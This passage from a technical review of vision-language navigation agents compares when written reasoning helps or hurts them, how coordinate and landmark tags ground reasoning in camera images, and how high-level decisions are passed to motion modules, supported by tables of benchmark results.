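| InternVL3-2B | 13.5% | 8.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5's 2.5-point difference amounts to five of the test's 200 runs and could easily be chance. GPT-5 also reasons internally by default, so the prompt may have changed little beyond its written output. The losses for the smaller models are more convincing, and the larger InternVL3-8B's score also fell, from 28.0% to 19.0%. Unlike the agents in *Aux-Think*, none of these models had trained on reasoning traces for the correct route, so that mismatch can't explain their losses.

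Zhao and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it mostly concerned the current view and the latest part of the instruction. They had prompted the models to use their history and, in some versions, a written map of the places they had seen. The models made little use of either, although the history rarely exceeded their context window. In the running example, such an agent would describe the door ahead accurately without checking how many doors it had already passed.

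The researchers also examined every run of one Qwen agent that had a map. It failed in 148 runs, and 131 of those failures were navigation errors rather than malformed output. In 106 of the 131, the agent went round in loops. Trouble recognising rooms, stairs or objects caused most of the loops.

However, 42 of the 52 successful runs also contained loops, usually near the goal, so loops appeared in 81% of both navigation failures and successes. They show that the agent lost track of where it had been, but their presence alone doesn't separate failed runs from successful ones. They also don't explain the harm from reasoning prompts, since this agent's 26% success rate matches that of the version without such a prompt.

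One experiment suggests that better reasoning would help. Researchers took 25 runs in which every open model had failed and let Qwen2.5-VL-7B consult a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, when it got into trouble. With this help, Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded in 13 of the runs. Showing it examples of typical mistakes led to success in at most four.

The comparison overstates the helper's benefit. Some runs chosen because they had failed might succeed on a second attempt without help. Also, "trouble" included heading in a badly wrong direction, which is hard to detect without knowing the right one, so the signal to ask for help may itself have been valuable information.

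Two other studies of general-purpose models suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends on where the agent gets its information. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that letting Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 think before each action improved their perception and planning scores but lowered their success at navigating and at aligning precisely with a target. In *GROKE* (2026), where the agent had no camera and followed outdoor routes on a text map, more thinking improved navigation. Each extra percentage point of success used about 1,356 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which cost 1.6 US cents.

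In the text-only task, the model could work out the route from facts already given in words. A camera-based agent first has to get those facts from images, and more reasoning doesn't necessarily help it see the corridor accurately. Reasoning before moving may also be becoming more useful as models improve, since GPT-6 Astra navigates better when it reasons more.

### Learning from reasoning without writing it

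Zuo and colleagues' agent, FantasyVLN, extends the training-only approach. It learns to produce an action in four ways: directly, after text, after an imagined view of what lies ahead, and after both. To save time, it represents each imagined view as 30 compressed tokens instead of a full picture. In normal use, it produces the action directly.

The researchers tested it on LH-VLN, a benchmark in which the agent has to reach several destinations in sequence and stop within 1 metre of each. Complete success is so rare, 2.44% for the best version, that the share of individual stages completed is more informative. A version trained without any reasoning completed 2.01% of them. The others did better:

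| What the agent learned to reason with | Reasoning written out in use | Action produced directly |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 8.26% | 6.06% |
| Imagined views | 7.34% | 11.19% |
| Both | 8.62% | 11.01% |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that producing the action directly works better overall, and their results for imagined views support this. With text, however, the agent did better when it wrote out its reasoning, which is the opposite of the result in *Aux-Think*, although the numbers are too small to conclude much from. The complete-success rates are consistent with a test of about 205 tasks, in which 2.44% would be five successes and the two text versions would have two and one.

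Another comparison casts doubt on whether reasoning itself produced the gain. During training, the researchers pushed the actions that followed reasoning towards the ones the model predicted directly, so that its four modes would not conflict. Without this step, the agent trained in all four modes completed only 2.39% of stages, hardly more than the agent trained without any reasoning. Adding reasoning traces to the training data without this alignment might therefore bring almost no improvement.

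### Reasoning only at difficult points

Most steps on a route need little thought. An agent halfway down a corridor can usually keep going, but at a junction it has to work out which way the instruction means. In *VLingNav*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide for itself when to reason. At each step, the model first writes a marker that switches reasoning on or off. When reasoning is on, it describes the scene, assesses whether it has been there before, and adds a short summary to a memory it can read later.

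VLingNav searches for named objects, follows people and finds places shown in a photograph. None of these tasks supplies a route description, so the results may not carry over fully to VLN. Success rates were:

| When the agent reasons | Object search | Following a person | Finding a pictured place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 36.2% | 62.7% | 56.3% |
| Every step | 25.3% | 59.8% | 19.6% |
| Every 5th step | 42.5% | 68.5% | 48.2% |
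| Every 20th step | 39.7% | 66.2% | 51.3% |
| When it chooses (2.1% of steps) | 50.1% | 67.6% | 60.8% |

Reasoning at every step also did harm here, raising the agent's collision rate from 6.28 to 26.3 when it followed people. When the agent chose when to reason, it outperformed the version without reasoning by 4.5 to 13.9 points across all three tasks, and it still processed about 2.5 images per second on a real four-legged robot.

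Some of that gain comes from memory. An agent that never reasons never writes summaries either, so the comparison removes both. When Wang, Luo and colleagues removed only the written memory, the object-search score fell from 50.1% to 45.2%. By that measure, about 5 of the 14 points depend on the written memory. Training may also have affected the every-step result, because only about a sixth of the model's navigation training examples contained reasoning, and the model may not have been used to reasoning constantly.

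*Embodied-Navigator* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against a general collapse on R2R-CE itself. Its agent succeeded in 66.8% of runs when it reasoned at every step. When it chose when to reason, it did so at 26.3% of steps and succeeded in 66.2% of runs. On a fixed schedule, it reasoned at 36.2% of steps but succeeded in only 60.1% of runs.

After reinforcement learning, the agent did more of its reasoning at doorways, at crossroads and near the target, and the share done in straight corridors fell from 38% to 11%. The agent reasoned in all three settings, so the experiment shows the value of good timing but not how the agent would have performed without reasoning.

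R3 splits the work between two models. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Run, Ruminate, and Regulate*, use a fast navigation model with 160 million parameters for ordinary steps and bring in GPT-4o when something seems wrong. There are three triggers:

- the agent has visited one place more than four times, or its path has grown too long
- a small network that scores the route so far predicts failure
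- the fast model wants to stop, and GPT-4o judges that this is not the destination

GPT-4o then describes the surroundings, makes a plan and chooses each move until the run ends. It can also send the agent back to the start.

The main comparison used REVERIE, a test on the photograph graph whose instructions name a distant object instead of describing a route. The fast model alone succeeded in 51.4% of runs and the full system in 53.8%. On ordinary R2R instructions, success rose from 75% to 77%. GPT-4 succeeded in only 10% of R2R runs when it chose every move, so a model that navigates poorly on its own can still help when the fast model runs into trouble.

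The second model has to be a capable reasoner, though. When MiniGPT-4, a much weaker model, replaced GPT-4o, success on REVERIE fell to 49.4%, below that of the fast model alone. Timing matters just as much. Without the network that predicts failure, the system succeeded in 51.7% of runs, and nearly all of the gain from GPT-4o disappeared. R3 needs about a fifth of the inference time of other agents that rely on a large language model, because it doesn't call GPT-4o on routine steps. Unlike the other comparisons, R3's measures the value of calling a second, larger model, which isn't quite the same as the value of writing reasoning down.

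### When written reasoning has helped

Reasoning at every step ruined two agents' performance but worked well for a third, so how often an agent reasons doesn't by itself determine whether reasoning helps. Reasoning did the most harm when a fairly small model, trained mainly by imitation, wrote at every step. It helped more reliably when the agent used it at junctions or after signs of trouble, and when the reasoning model was strong enough to correct the model controlling movement. It also helped when the relevant facts were already in words, on a written map or in the agent's own notes.

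These conditions tend to occur together. VLingNav and the agent in *Embodied-Navigator* were both trained on their own runs, where their mistakes could affect what happened next, and both learned when to reason. No experiment has yet varied one condition while holding the others fixed, so it is unclear which of them prevents the collapse.

When the model is small and the robot has to keep moving, the sensible starting point is an agent that acts directly and learns from reasoning traces only as a separate training task. Any version that writes out its reasoning should have to beat this agent on both success rate and time. The comparison should also include a version that reasons the same amount on a fixed schedule, to test whether the reasoning agent has learned when to think.

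The agent in *Aux-Think* acts directly and can still explain itself on request, but the explanation plays no part in choosing the action, which is a drawback for the tester.

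## Tying the reasoning to what the camera shows

A vision-language model writes its reasoning one word at a time, choosing each word based on the camera image, the instruction and the words it has already written. The probability of word k is p(wₖ | o, I, w₁ … wₖ₋₁), where o is the image and I the instruction. The image is available at every step, but the formula doesn't require it to affect the choice of word. If the instruction and the earlier words already make "sofa" likely, the model can write "sofa" even if the image shows no sofa.

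This is how the agent in the running example can pass an armchair and report the sofa. The instruction mentions a sofa on the right, and living rooms usually have one, so "I am passing the sofa on my right" is a likely sentence even without the image. That sentence becomes part of the input for the next one, which might be "Now I need the second door." The second sentence follows from the first, and nothing makes the model check the first against the image of the armchair.

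When three doors are in view, the phrase "the second door" is also ambiguous unless the reader knows where the count started. An agent counting from the armchair and one counting from the sofa could use the same phrase for different doors.

### What written reasoning does to seeing

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, measured the effect of written reasoning on twelve tasks involving still images. They ran 14 general-purpose models twice, once asking for the answer alone and once asking for reasoning first, and also studied eight models built to reason at length. The largest average changes among the 14 were:

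| Task | Change with written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1% |
| Questions about several images | +4.9% |
| Science | +2.9% |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3% |
| Locating a described object | −4.6% |
| Counting objects | −4.8% |

An agent looking for the second door past the sofa has to locate a described object and count. The tests had only 300 questions on locating and 200 on counting, so the exact sizes of the losses are uncertain.

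Two of the published examples show how the losses come about. In both, the answer followed from the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning already no longer matched the image. InternVL3-38B had to draw a box around a "pink shirt", but it began by writing about the person wearing the shirt and ended up planning a box from the top of the head to the bottom of the trousers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to count nine objects, but it listed only seven by colour and type, then answered "7".

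To see when this happens, Jin and colleagues also cut each passage of reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model rechecked its logic and where it rechecked the image. Rechecking of the logic peaked around the middle, while rechecking of the image declined steadily from start to finish. In one model, Kimi-VL, attention weights (roughly, how much each new word draws on each part of the input) shifted from the image towards the model's own text. Attention weights are only a loose guide to what influences a word, but this shift fits the rest of the evidence. When the researchers hid the crucial part of a picture behind a mosaic, the models expressed more doubt but still seldom declined to answer.

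Reasoning can still help an agent, depending on the task. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) compares nine models with and without written reasoning on questions about streaming video, which is closer to what a moving agent sees. Reasoning raised accuracy by 3.9 points on questions that combine several frames and lowered it by 1.0 point on questions about the current view. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar split across 12 models, with gains of about 14 points on two tasks, losses of 7 to 9 on two others, and an average change of only 0.9. A navigation agent needs to combine frames to judge its progress and see the current view to find the sofa, so a builder would want reasoning to help with the first without hurting the second.

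The simplest remedies direct the model back to the image as it reasons. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) proposes feeding the image in again at regular intervals, or prompting the model to attend to it at selected steps. Either might stop the drift. But the model would still write "I am passing the sofa" without indicating which object it means, so a tester would not know where in the image to check.

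### Coordinates inside the reasoning

Another approach makes the model write down where each thing is. In ViGoRL, a method presented in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025), every reasoning step is a pair

nₜ = ⟨sₜ, (xₜ, yₜ)⟩

where sₜ is a thought and (xₜ, yₜ) is the point in the image that it concerns. Later steps depend on these points as well as on the words.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, attach coordinates to objects rather than to steps. A sentence that mentions a mug and a chair gets two tags, and a sentence of pure logic gets none. Each tag contains a name and either a point or a box, with coordinates from 0 to 1000 on both axes.

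Accurate training examples were the hard part. The researchers collected reasoning that had led to correct answers, and a language model listed the objects it relied on. Another model then searched for each object using SAM 3, a segmentation model that outlines whatever matches a short noun phrase. The coordinates came from those outlines, and the language model that inserted the tags never handled them, so it could not invent them. This produced 19,909 passages with 107,613 tags. After training on these passages, the model went through reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct answers and accurate tags.

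The table shows accuracy for Gemma3-4B, the small model they trained, on two tests of spatial reasoning and two of counting.

| Test | Original model | Reasoning without tags | Point tags | Box tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial | 49.1% | 20.5% | 60.9% | 59.9% |
| MultihopSpatial | 22.7% | 4.8% | 37.0% | 37.7% |
| TallyBench | 33.3% | 21.7% | 39.3% | 38.8% |
| CountQA | 9.9% | 4.3% | 11.7% | 11.2% |

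Neither comparison behind these seemingly large gains isolates the effect of the tags. The version without tags is a very weak baseline because its reasoning grew shorter and shorter during reinforcement learning until its results collapsed. The original model had no extra training, whereas the tagged models were trained on datasets that included the training portion of MultihopSpatial.

Yan, Xue and colleagues ran a fairer test in *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (2026). They took passages of ordinary reasoning, made a second version with accurate image points added, and trained Qwen3-VL-8B three times on each version. Adding the image points raised accuracy on two counting tests by 3.6 and 2.6 percentage points, but made no statistically significant difference on nine tests of spatial reasoning and fine visual detail. After reinforcement learning, the counting gains remained,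 but the model trained with image points scored 1.7 to 5.5 percentage points lower than the model trained without them on three of the spatial tests.

They also tested whether models use the coordinates they write. They replaced each coordinate with a random one as soon as the model produced it, then let the model continue. Scrambling the coordinates after the reasoning was complete would have been too late, because the model might already have concluded that "A is to the left of B". For four published models, the replacement changed accuracy on spatial and perception tests by less than a point. On counting, two of the four lost about 3 points.

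When Yan and colleagues scrambled the coordinates in their own model, its score on MultihopSpatial fell by 3.6 points, even though it had never scored higher there than the model without coordinates. A model can therefore depend on coordinates even when they don't improve its score.

They argue that coordinates help when words can't single out the object. In pictures of tangled, identical wires, a model trained to trace a wire using coordinates succeeded in 69.3% of cases, while one trained to describe positions in words succeeded in 24.4%. When the researchers printed labels along the wires, words worked better than coordinates. The same reversal occurred when models counted scattered shapes and when they followed arrows.

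Most photographs are more like the labelled wires, since "the red car near the entrance" is enough to identify a car, but a corridor of identical doors is more like the unlabelled ones. Descriptions of the doors also go out of date as the agent moves, because the second door on the left becomes the first once the agent passes one. If the explanation is right, landmark tags should help a navigation agent most with repeated objects and counting, and least with a single conspicuous object such as a sofa.

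Current general-purpose models differ widely in this ability. BrickVision, a test by Yan and colleagues, uses piles of toy bricks that are hard to tell apart in words, and models answer most questions by giving points in the image. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 26.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 18.9%.

### Numbers drawn on the picture

A builder can also supply the references in advance, by drawing them on the image before the model reasons about it. Tong, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ViSA-Enhanced Aerial VLN*, do this for drones that look for a described object in a city. Their agent, ViSA, uses a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, without navigation training. In a first call, the model detects everything that might be relevant in the view from above, and the system puts a number on each candidate. In a second call, the model checks the candidates in three stages:

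1. Does the numbered object look as described?
2. Does it stand in the right relation to other numbered objects?
3. Is it in the right place relative to known landmarks?

In one run, the drone had to find a red car in a car park behind a tram depot. The first image contained a red car (number 1) and the depot (number 3). The model rejected 1 because it was in front of 3, then had the detection stage look for a red car behind the depot. The system found one at the next viewpoint, and the drone stopped 0.18 metres from the target.

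On CityNav, a test in which the drone must stop within 20 metres of the object, ViSA succeeded in 36.1% of runs in unfamiliar areas. FlightGPT, the best trained agent in the comparison, managed 21.2%. Both knew the names, positions and outlines of the city's landmarks beforehand, so they had far more to go on than an agent in an unknown building. Tong and colleagues then removed parts of ViSA on a set of easier runs:

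| Numbers on the image | Staged checking | Success |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 30.2% |
| no | yes | 20.8% |
| yes | no | 20.1% |
| no | no | 10.8% |

Numbering the candidates adds about 9 points with or without staged checking, so each part seems to make its own contribution, although the researchers conclude that the two depend on each other. Numbering should therefore be worth trying even in an agent that doesn't check candidates in stages.

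The example with the red car also shows that the numbers identify objects only within one picture. The car the model rejected was number 1, and so was the car it accepted from the next viewpoint. This limit matters little for a drone that judges each picture separately, but an agent that has to count doors needs to know whether it has already counted the door in front of it.

### One reasoning step in GroundingVLN

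Li and colleagues' agent, GroundingVLN, writes tagged reasoning for a moving camera. Before setting off, it splits the instruction into ordered subtasks: leave the kitchen, pass the sofa on the right, stop at the second door. At every decision, it reasons in four stages in a fixed order.

The agent's input is a strip of three pictures showing the views to the left, ahead and to the right. Horizontal coordinates run from 0 at the strip's left edge to 1000 at its right, so the view ahead covers roughly 333 to 667. Vertical coordinates run from 0 at the top to 1000 at the bottom. One tag marks a landmark the agent has just identified, another marks a landmark it identified earlier that is visible again, and a third marks the spot on the floor where it plans to go.

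Here is an invented step for the running example, with the tags in braces. The agent is level with the armchair, and the sofa has come into view.

| Stage | What the model works out | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| History recall | how it has moved and what it has seen | I walked forward 3 metres, out of the kitchen, towards an armchair. |
| Current perception | which relevant things are visible, and where | {seen before: armchair, 850, 640} is beside me. {new: sofa, 610, 560} is ahead on the right. {new: door, 420, 470} is ahead on the left. |
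| Progress estimate | which parts of the instruction are complete | I have left the kitchen. The sofa is still ahead, so I have not passed it. |
| Future plan | the next place to go, given the earliest unfinished part | Go past the sofa, to {target: floor beside the sofa, 500, 590}. |

The GroundingVLN agent then outputs a decision to move, turn or stop, and a decision to move always includes the target point.

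A tester who doubts the second row can check whether there is a sofa at the point (610, 560). If the model had mistaken the armchair for the sofa, its tag would land on the armchair. Li and colleagues automate a version of this check with SAM 3 in their training reward.

The tags don't make the claims true, though. The model writes coordinates piece by piece, as it writes words, and can get them wrong. Claims about progress, such as "I have left the kitchen", are even harder to check because they refer to things that may no longer be in the picture. At best, the agent can base them on landmarks it tagged earlier. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the agent has entered a kitchen and remembers seeing a sink and an oven. It recognises that entering the room doesn't mean it has passed them, and chooses a target further along the aisle.

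### Recognising the same sofa from a new angle

Coordinates are valid only for the picture they came from. Suppose the sofa is 4 metres ahead of the agent and 1 metre to the right, or 14 degrees to the right of straight ahead. After the agent walks 2 metres forward, the sofa is 27 degrees to the right, so its coordinates have changed although it hasn't moved. From the next spot, a plant may hide it completely.

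If every training example treated its image separately, the labels could go wrong in two ways. A tag might slip from one door to a similar door nearby, or a landmark might vanish from the record whenever something blocked the view. Li and colleagues therefore wrote an annotation program that gives each landmark a lasting identity:

1. When a landmark first gets a tag, the program combines the tagged point with the depth reading there and the camera's position to calculate where the landmark is in the building. It stores that position under a unique identity. It ignores landmarks more than 5 metres away.
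2. SAM 3 starts following the landmark through every frame between one decision and the next.
3. At the next decision, the program reprojects the stored position, meaning that it calculates where the landmark should appear in the new image.
4. If the reprojection is not valid, the program uses SAM 3's outline to find the landmark and recalculates its position from the depth readings inside the outline.
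5. The program accepts the new position only if it lies within 2 metres of the old one.
6. If the landmark is out of sight, the program keeps its last position for up to five decision points. When the landmark reappears, it gets the "seen before" tag with its new coordinates.

The program also merges two records when their labels match and their outlines overlap by more than half. It leaves out broad areas such as floors and hallways, which have no definite position to follow.

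The 2-metre limit in step 5 is a compromise. A sofa may itself be 2 metres long, and the program may measure one end from the kitchen and the other from the hall, so a much tighter limit would reject correct matches. But "the second door" is hardest to find in corridors where the doors are close together, and if they are less than 2 metres apart, the limit can't prevent a label from moving to the next door. The program then has to rely on SAM 3 to distinguish them.

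Li and colleagues use this procedure only to prepare the training data. In use, the high-level model receives colour images without depth, along with up to three earlier images and passages of its own reasoning. It relies on what it learned from the consistent labels, and if it confuses two doors, it has no stored position with which to correct the mistake.

### What the tags contributed

Li and colleagues tested the tags by removing them, and tested the alignment by turning it off during annotation and retraining the agent on the result. Results on R2R-CE were:

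| Version | Success | Oracle success | Gap | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 69.9% | 74.8% | 4.9 | 64.1 |
| No landmark tags | 66.1% | 68.8% | 2.7 | 62.8 |
| Landmark tags not aligned over time | 62.2% | 67.8% | 5.6 | 58.1 |

The landmark tags raised success by 3.8 points. Without alignment, the agent scored 3.9 points lower than the version with no landmark tags, so inconsistent tags were apparently worse than no tags. An agent trained on inconsistent tags has seen examples in which different doors were tagged as the same one, so it may rely on a wrong tag, whereas an untagged agent has to work out from the picture and its own words which door it has counted.

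The oracle column shows that the two weaker versions came within 3 metres of the goal almost equally often, in 68.8% and 67.8% of runs. Most of the difference between them arose afterwards: the version with inconsistent tags failed to stop there in 5.6% of runs, compared with 2.7% for the version without tags. This is consistent with false identities mainly disrupting the agent's judgement of whether it has arrived, which often depends on what it has already passed.

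On this test, 3.9 points is about 72 runs, which is unlikely to be due to luck in the runs alone. But Li and colleagues give only one result per version, and retraining the same agent can also shift the score. They say they retrained the agent for the alignment test but don't say whether they did so when they removed the tags, so the two versions may differ in more than their tags.

The landmark tags don't explain most of GroundingVLN's performance either. Without them, it still came within 0.3 points of ABot-N0, the strongest earlier agent in the comparison. Removing the reinforcement-learning stage lowered its score by 12.7 points, more than three times the drop from removing the tags.

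In the 100 R2R-CE runs that Li and colleagues checked by hand, the agent acted correctly nearly twice as often when it had placed its landmarks correctly. But cluttered views can make the agent both misplace landmarks and act wrongly, and this alone could explain a difference this large.

Suppose half the decisions fall in clear views and half in dark or cluttered ones. The agent places its landmarks correctly 90% of the time in clear views and 30% of the time in dark or cluttered ones, and it acts correctly at the same rates. Within each kind of view, the two are independent. Over all decisions, the agent then acts correctly in 75% of the cases where its landmarks are right and in 37.5% of the cases where they are wrong. The difficulty of the view alone produces this factor-of-two difference. GroundingVLN's training may strengthen the association, since it rewards correct landmarks only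 when the decision is also correct.

The tag removal is better evidence because the buildings and instructions stay the same, but it can't show that the agent uses its tags as it moves. Learning to place landmarks may instead have improved the model's perception, just as training on explanations improved the agent in *Aux-Think*, even though it wrote none while navigating. Yan and colleagues' scrambling test could separate these possibilities. A tester would replace the sofa's coordinates with random ones as GroundingVLN writes them, leave the images alone, and see whether the agent chooses a different target or miscounts the doors. If nothing changed, the agent would be navigating without the coordinates, though they would still be useful to the tester.

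## Choosing how a decision is handed to the motion module

An agent can locate a sofa correctly and still give its motion module only the instruction "forward". The form of the decision limits how much of the high-level model's understanding can affect the movement, and builders have tried five main forms.

Suppose the agent has just left the kitchen and has to pass the sofa on its right. The sofa is 3 metres ahead and slightly to the right, with open floor to its left. The agent has to walk about 5 metres to get past.

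| Form of decision | Output for the sofa | What the high-level model must know | What is lost | How failure looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | "forward", about 20 times | how each small step changes the view | where the steps are meant to lead | drifting, or turning back and forth |
| Verbal commands | "move forward 75 centimetres", about seven times | distances and angles in real units | the place the command was meant to reach | stopping short, or clipping the sofa |
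| Choice among waypoints | "candidate 3" | which candidate fits the instruction | every place the predictor did not propose | a clean walk to the wrong place |
| Pixel goal | the image point (500, 590) | where the right patch of floor appears in the image | the reason for the choice, and the side to pass on | an accurate walk to a misplaced point |
| Latent goal | lists of numbers | whatever training taught it to encode | a target that people can read | a smooth path with no stated target to check |

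### What each form asks of the model

NaVid and StreamVLN output the simulator's own primitive actions. The output doesn't record where the agent is heading, such as the far end of a sofa, so the model has to work this out again at every call. *Goal2Pixel* (Bao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that training is also ambiguous. The agent could pass the sofa by veering left at once or two steps later, but only the choice in the recorded route counts as correct.

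Even the way actions are written affects how often an agent succeeds. *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping* (2026) reports that an agent trained to write "forward", "left" and "right" had a success rate 5.44 percentage points higher than one trained to write arrows. The same agent also outperformed one that wrote "move forward" and "turn left".

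NaVILA, an agent for legged robots, writes commands in words, each with a distance or an angle, and a separate motion module works out the footsteps. The model that writes the commands doesn't have to control every small movement, but it has to judge distances from images. Where a command such as "move forward 75 centimetres" takes the robot also depends on where it is standing and which way it is facing. If a chair forces the robot to step aside, the command doesn't specify a spot for the motion module to return to.

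ETPNav and SmartWay use a separate predictor to propose reachable waypoints, and the high-level model picks one. *NavJev* (2026) writes the available decisions at step t as

Aₜ = {w¹, …, wᴹ, STOP}

where each candidate w has a direction and a distance. The agent finds the candidates from 12 colour-and-depth views that cover the full circle. This turns navigation into a multiple-choice question, which Wang and colleagues credit in their survey with making long routes easier to plan. But if the predictor proposes nothing beyond the sofa, the model can't choose to go there, however well it understands the instruction.

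With a pixel goal, the model picks a point on any visible patch of floor, and the motion module calculates that point's position from depth. A place outside the image has no pixel, so the model needs another way to signal a turn. Bao and colleagues add grey strips to the image. A point in the left or right strip means turn that way, and a point in the bottom strip means stop. GroundingVLN instead outputs turns and stops as words.

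A point specifies where a path ends but not the route. Suppose the instruction is to keep the sofa on your right. If the model marks the floor behind the sofa, the shortest path may go round the right-hand side, leaving the sofa on the agent's left. The model has to mark open floor beside the sofa instead, so that any sensible path passes it on the correct side.

A latent goal could carry that preference without a carefully placed point, because the high-level model passes internal features instead of words or coordinates. The motion module has to learn to use those features, so a standard planner can't simply replace it.

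*NavForesee* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds a special token to the model's input, and a small network converts the resulting features into a short series of future waypoints. Each waypoint has a position (x, y), a heading and a flag for stopping. The waypoints are continuous values, so the agent doesn't have to choose from a list.

A model trained to predict positions as plain numbers can steer into an obstacle that has a good route on each side. Suppose half the training routes pass 1 metre to the obstacle's left (−1) and half pass 1 metre to its right (+1). The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. With absolute error, every value from −1 to +1 gives the same average error, so training doesn't push the prediction away from the middle.

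*GemNav* (2026) tests this problem on a robot. A model trained to predict positions by minimising absolute error drove into the obstacle in all ten trials. A version of the same model that predicted probabilities over a set of possible values avoided it in all ten and stopped an average of 0.48 metres from the goal. Pixel goals written as digits also use probabilities over a fixed set of symbols. NavForesee trains its waypoint predictions with squared error, so it could in principle have the averaging problem.

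### How many decisions a run needs

Passing the sofa takes about 20 primitive actions but perhaps only one or two pixel goals. Needing fewer decisions can make a whole run much more likely to succeed. If errors are independent and the agent can't repair them, the probability of getting all n decisions right is pⁿ, where p is the probability of getting each one right. At 98% accuracy per decision, that is 24% for 70 decisions, as in the earlier calculation for long tasks, but 83% for 9 decisions, which is close to the average of 9.26 calls per run that GroundingVLN makes to its high-level model.

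The comparison generously assumes that a pixel goal several metres away is as easy to get right as a quarter-metre step. But the agent that makes nine decisions could get each one right only 85.5% of the time and still match the 24% success rate of the agent that makes 70.

Bao and colleagues tested the effect of the number of decisions with an agent that outputs only pixels. They limited how many low-level steps it could take towards each point before it had to choose again. The results on R2R-CE were:

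| Most steps per decision | Decisions per run | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.9 | 36.1% |
| 2 | 14.8 | 42.4% |
| 5 | 7.8 | 54.1% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 53.6% |
| No limit | 2.5 | 40.5% |

The agent did best when the distance it walked on each decision was in the middle of the range. Bao and colleagues suggest that deciding too often makes the agent short-sighted, while walking too far on one decision delays any correction.

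These numbers also show how rough the pⁿ calculation is. A success rate of 54.1% with 7.75 decisions would imply 92.4% accuracy per decision. At that accuracy, the agent that made 31.9 decisions should have succeeded in only about 8% of runs, but it succeeded in 36.1%. The agent that made 2.54 decisions should have succeeded in about 82%, but it succeeded in 40.5%. Agents that decide often must be correcting many of their errors, and decisions that cover a long stretch must be less reliable. The calculation is a reason to avoid needless decisions, but a builder can't use it to choose how many an agent should make.

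### How DualVLN chooses and passes on a goal

DualVLN combines a pixel goal with a latent goal. Wei and colleagues made its training examples from recorded correct routes, as follows:

1. They project the rest of the route into the current camera image, so that each future position becomes a pixel.
2. They compare each position's distance from the camera with the depth reading at its pixel. If the position is farther away than the reading, something is in front of it, and they discard it.
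3. They use the farthest remaining position as the pixel goal.
4. If no future position is visible, they train the model to turn instead, with up to four 15-degree turns in one decision.

The agent can also tilt its camera down by 15 degrees before choosing a point. A camera mounted high on a robot may not show the nearby floor well, and a point above the floor would leave the intended distance unclear. In the running example, an agent that leaves the kitchen facing a wall might turn left twice, look down, and mark the floor beside the sofa.

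After the model writes the pixel coordinates, the system produces the latent goal by adding four learned tokens, called latent queries, to the end of the model's input. These tokens gather features from everything before them, including the instruction, the images, any turns and the coordinates. The motion module receives the resulting features and generates a path of 32 points.

The high-level model makes about 2 decisions per second and the motion module updates about 30 times per second, so the latent goal soon goes out of date. To allow for this, the motion module compares the image from the moment of the decision with the current one. It can then estimate how far the robot has gone and respond to anything that has moved into its way.

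Wei and colleagues tested each part of the goal by removing it. Performance dropped clearly when they deleted the written coordinates before the latent queries gathered their features. It also dropped when they removed the queries and gave the motion module the model's existing features for the coordinate text. They argue that the queries let the system learn which features are useful, whereas without them the motion module has to use fixed features as they are.

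The version without latent queries still passed on internal features, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same module would do with coordinates alone. Wei and colleagues came closer to testing this when they swapped in existing planners, which received a position calculated from the pixel, but the swap also changed the motion module.

In another check of 1,000 random samples, most predicted paths headed towards the pixel goal and passed near it. A tester can treat the goal's written coordinates as a fair guide to where the robot is planning to go, even though the motion module works from features that people can't read.

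### When the farthest visible point lies beyond a turn

A distant goal means the agent makes fewer decisions, but it can let the agent skip part of the instruction. Suppose the instruction is "Walk to the sofa, turn left, and stop at the second door," and the sofa is 4 metres straight ahead. The correct route goes to the sofa, turns left and continues for 3 metres along a row of doors. The agent can already see the end of this route across the open floor.

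DualVLN's rule would select that end point, which lies beyond the turn. The point is 5 metres away in a straight line, about 37 degrees to the left, but 7 metres away by the instructed route. An agent that walks straight there gets no closer than 2.4 metres to the sofa. It may also reach the row of doors partway along and start counting from the wrong door.

Li and colleagues avoid this by tying each pixel goal to the current subtask. They divide the training route into segments, one for each stage of the instruction, and choose

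q* = argmax Prog(q), for q in T ∩ S

where Prog(q) is how far along the route the point q lies. T is the stretch that the agent actually travelled between this decision and the next, and S is the segment for the current subtask. The point must also be visible and on walkable floor. They call the result a progress-aligned pixel goal.

With this rule, the goal would be the floor in front of the sofa. The agent would walk there, turn left, and only then choose a point near the doors. This takes more decisions than the shortcut, but it follows the instruction and makes it clearer where the counting starts.

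The rule requires the model to identify its current subtask. Annotations label the subtask during training, but in use the model has to infer it. If it wrongly infers that it has already reached the sofa, it will choose a point for the next subtask and may take the same shortcut.

Published results don't show how much the progress-aligned goal helps, because Li and colleagues didn't compare it with the farthest visible point while keeping everything else fixed. Their closest test removed the division into subtasks, which lowered success on R2R-CE from 69.9% to 68.1%. Oracle success barely changed (74.8% and 74.9%), so the agent came near the goal about as often but stopped there slightly less often. Success rates may also understate the value of the rule, because an agent that takes the shortcut can still count as successful.

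### Why the published scores don't rank the forms

The agents that use these forms differ in many ways besides their decisions. Most of the figures below come from Li and colleagues, and those for NavForesee come from Liu, Xie and colleagues. Success is measured on R2R-CE. A training example can be a whole route, a clip or a single step, depending on the agent.

| Agent | Form | Main sensors | Model parameters | Training examples | Success |
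|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | primitive actions | one colour camera | 7 billion | 1.28 million | 37.4% |
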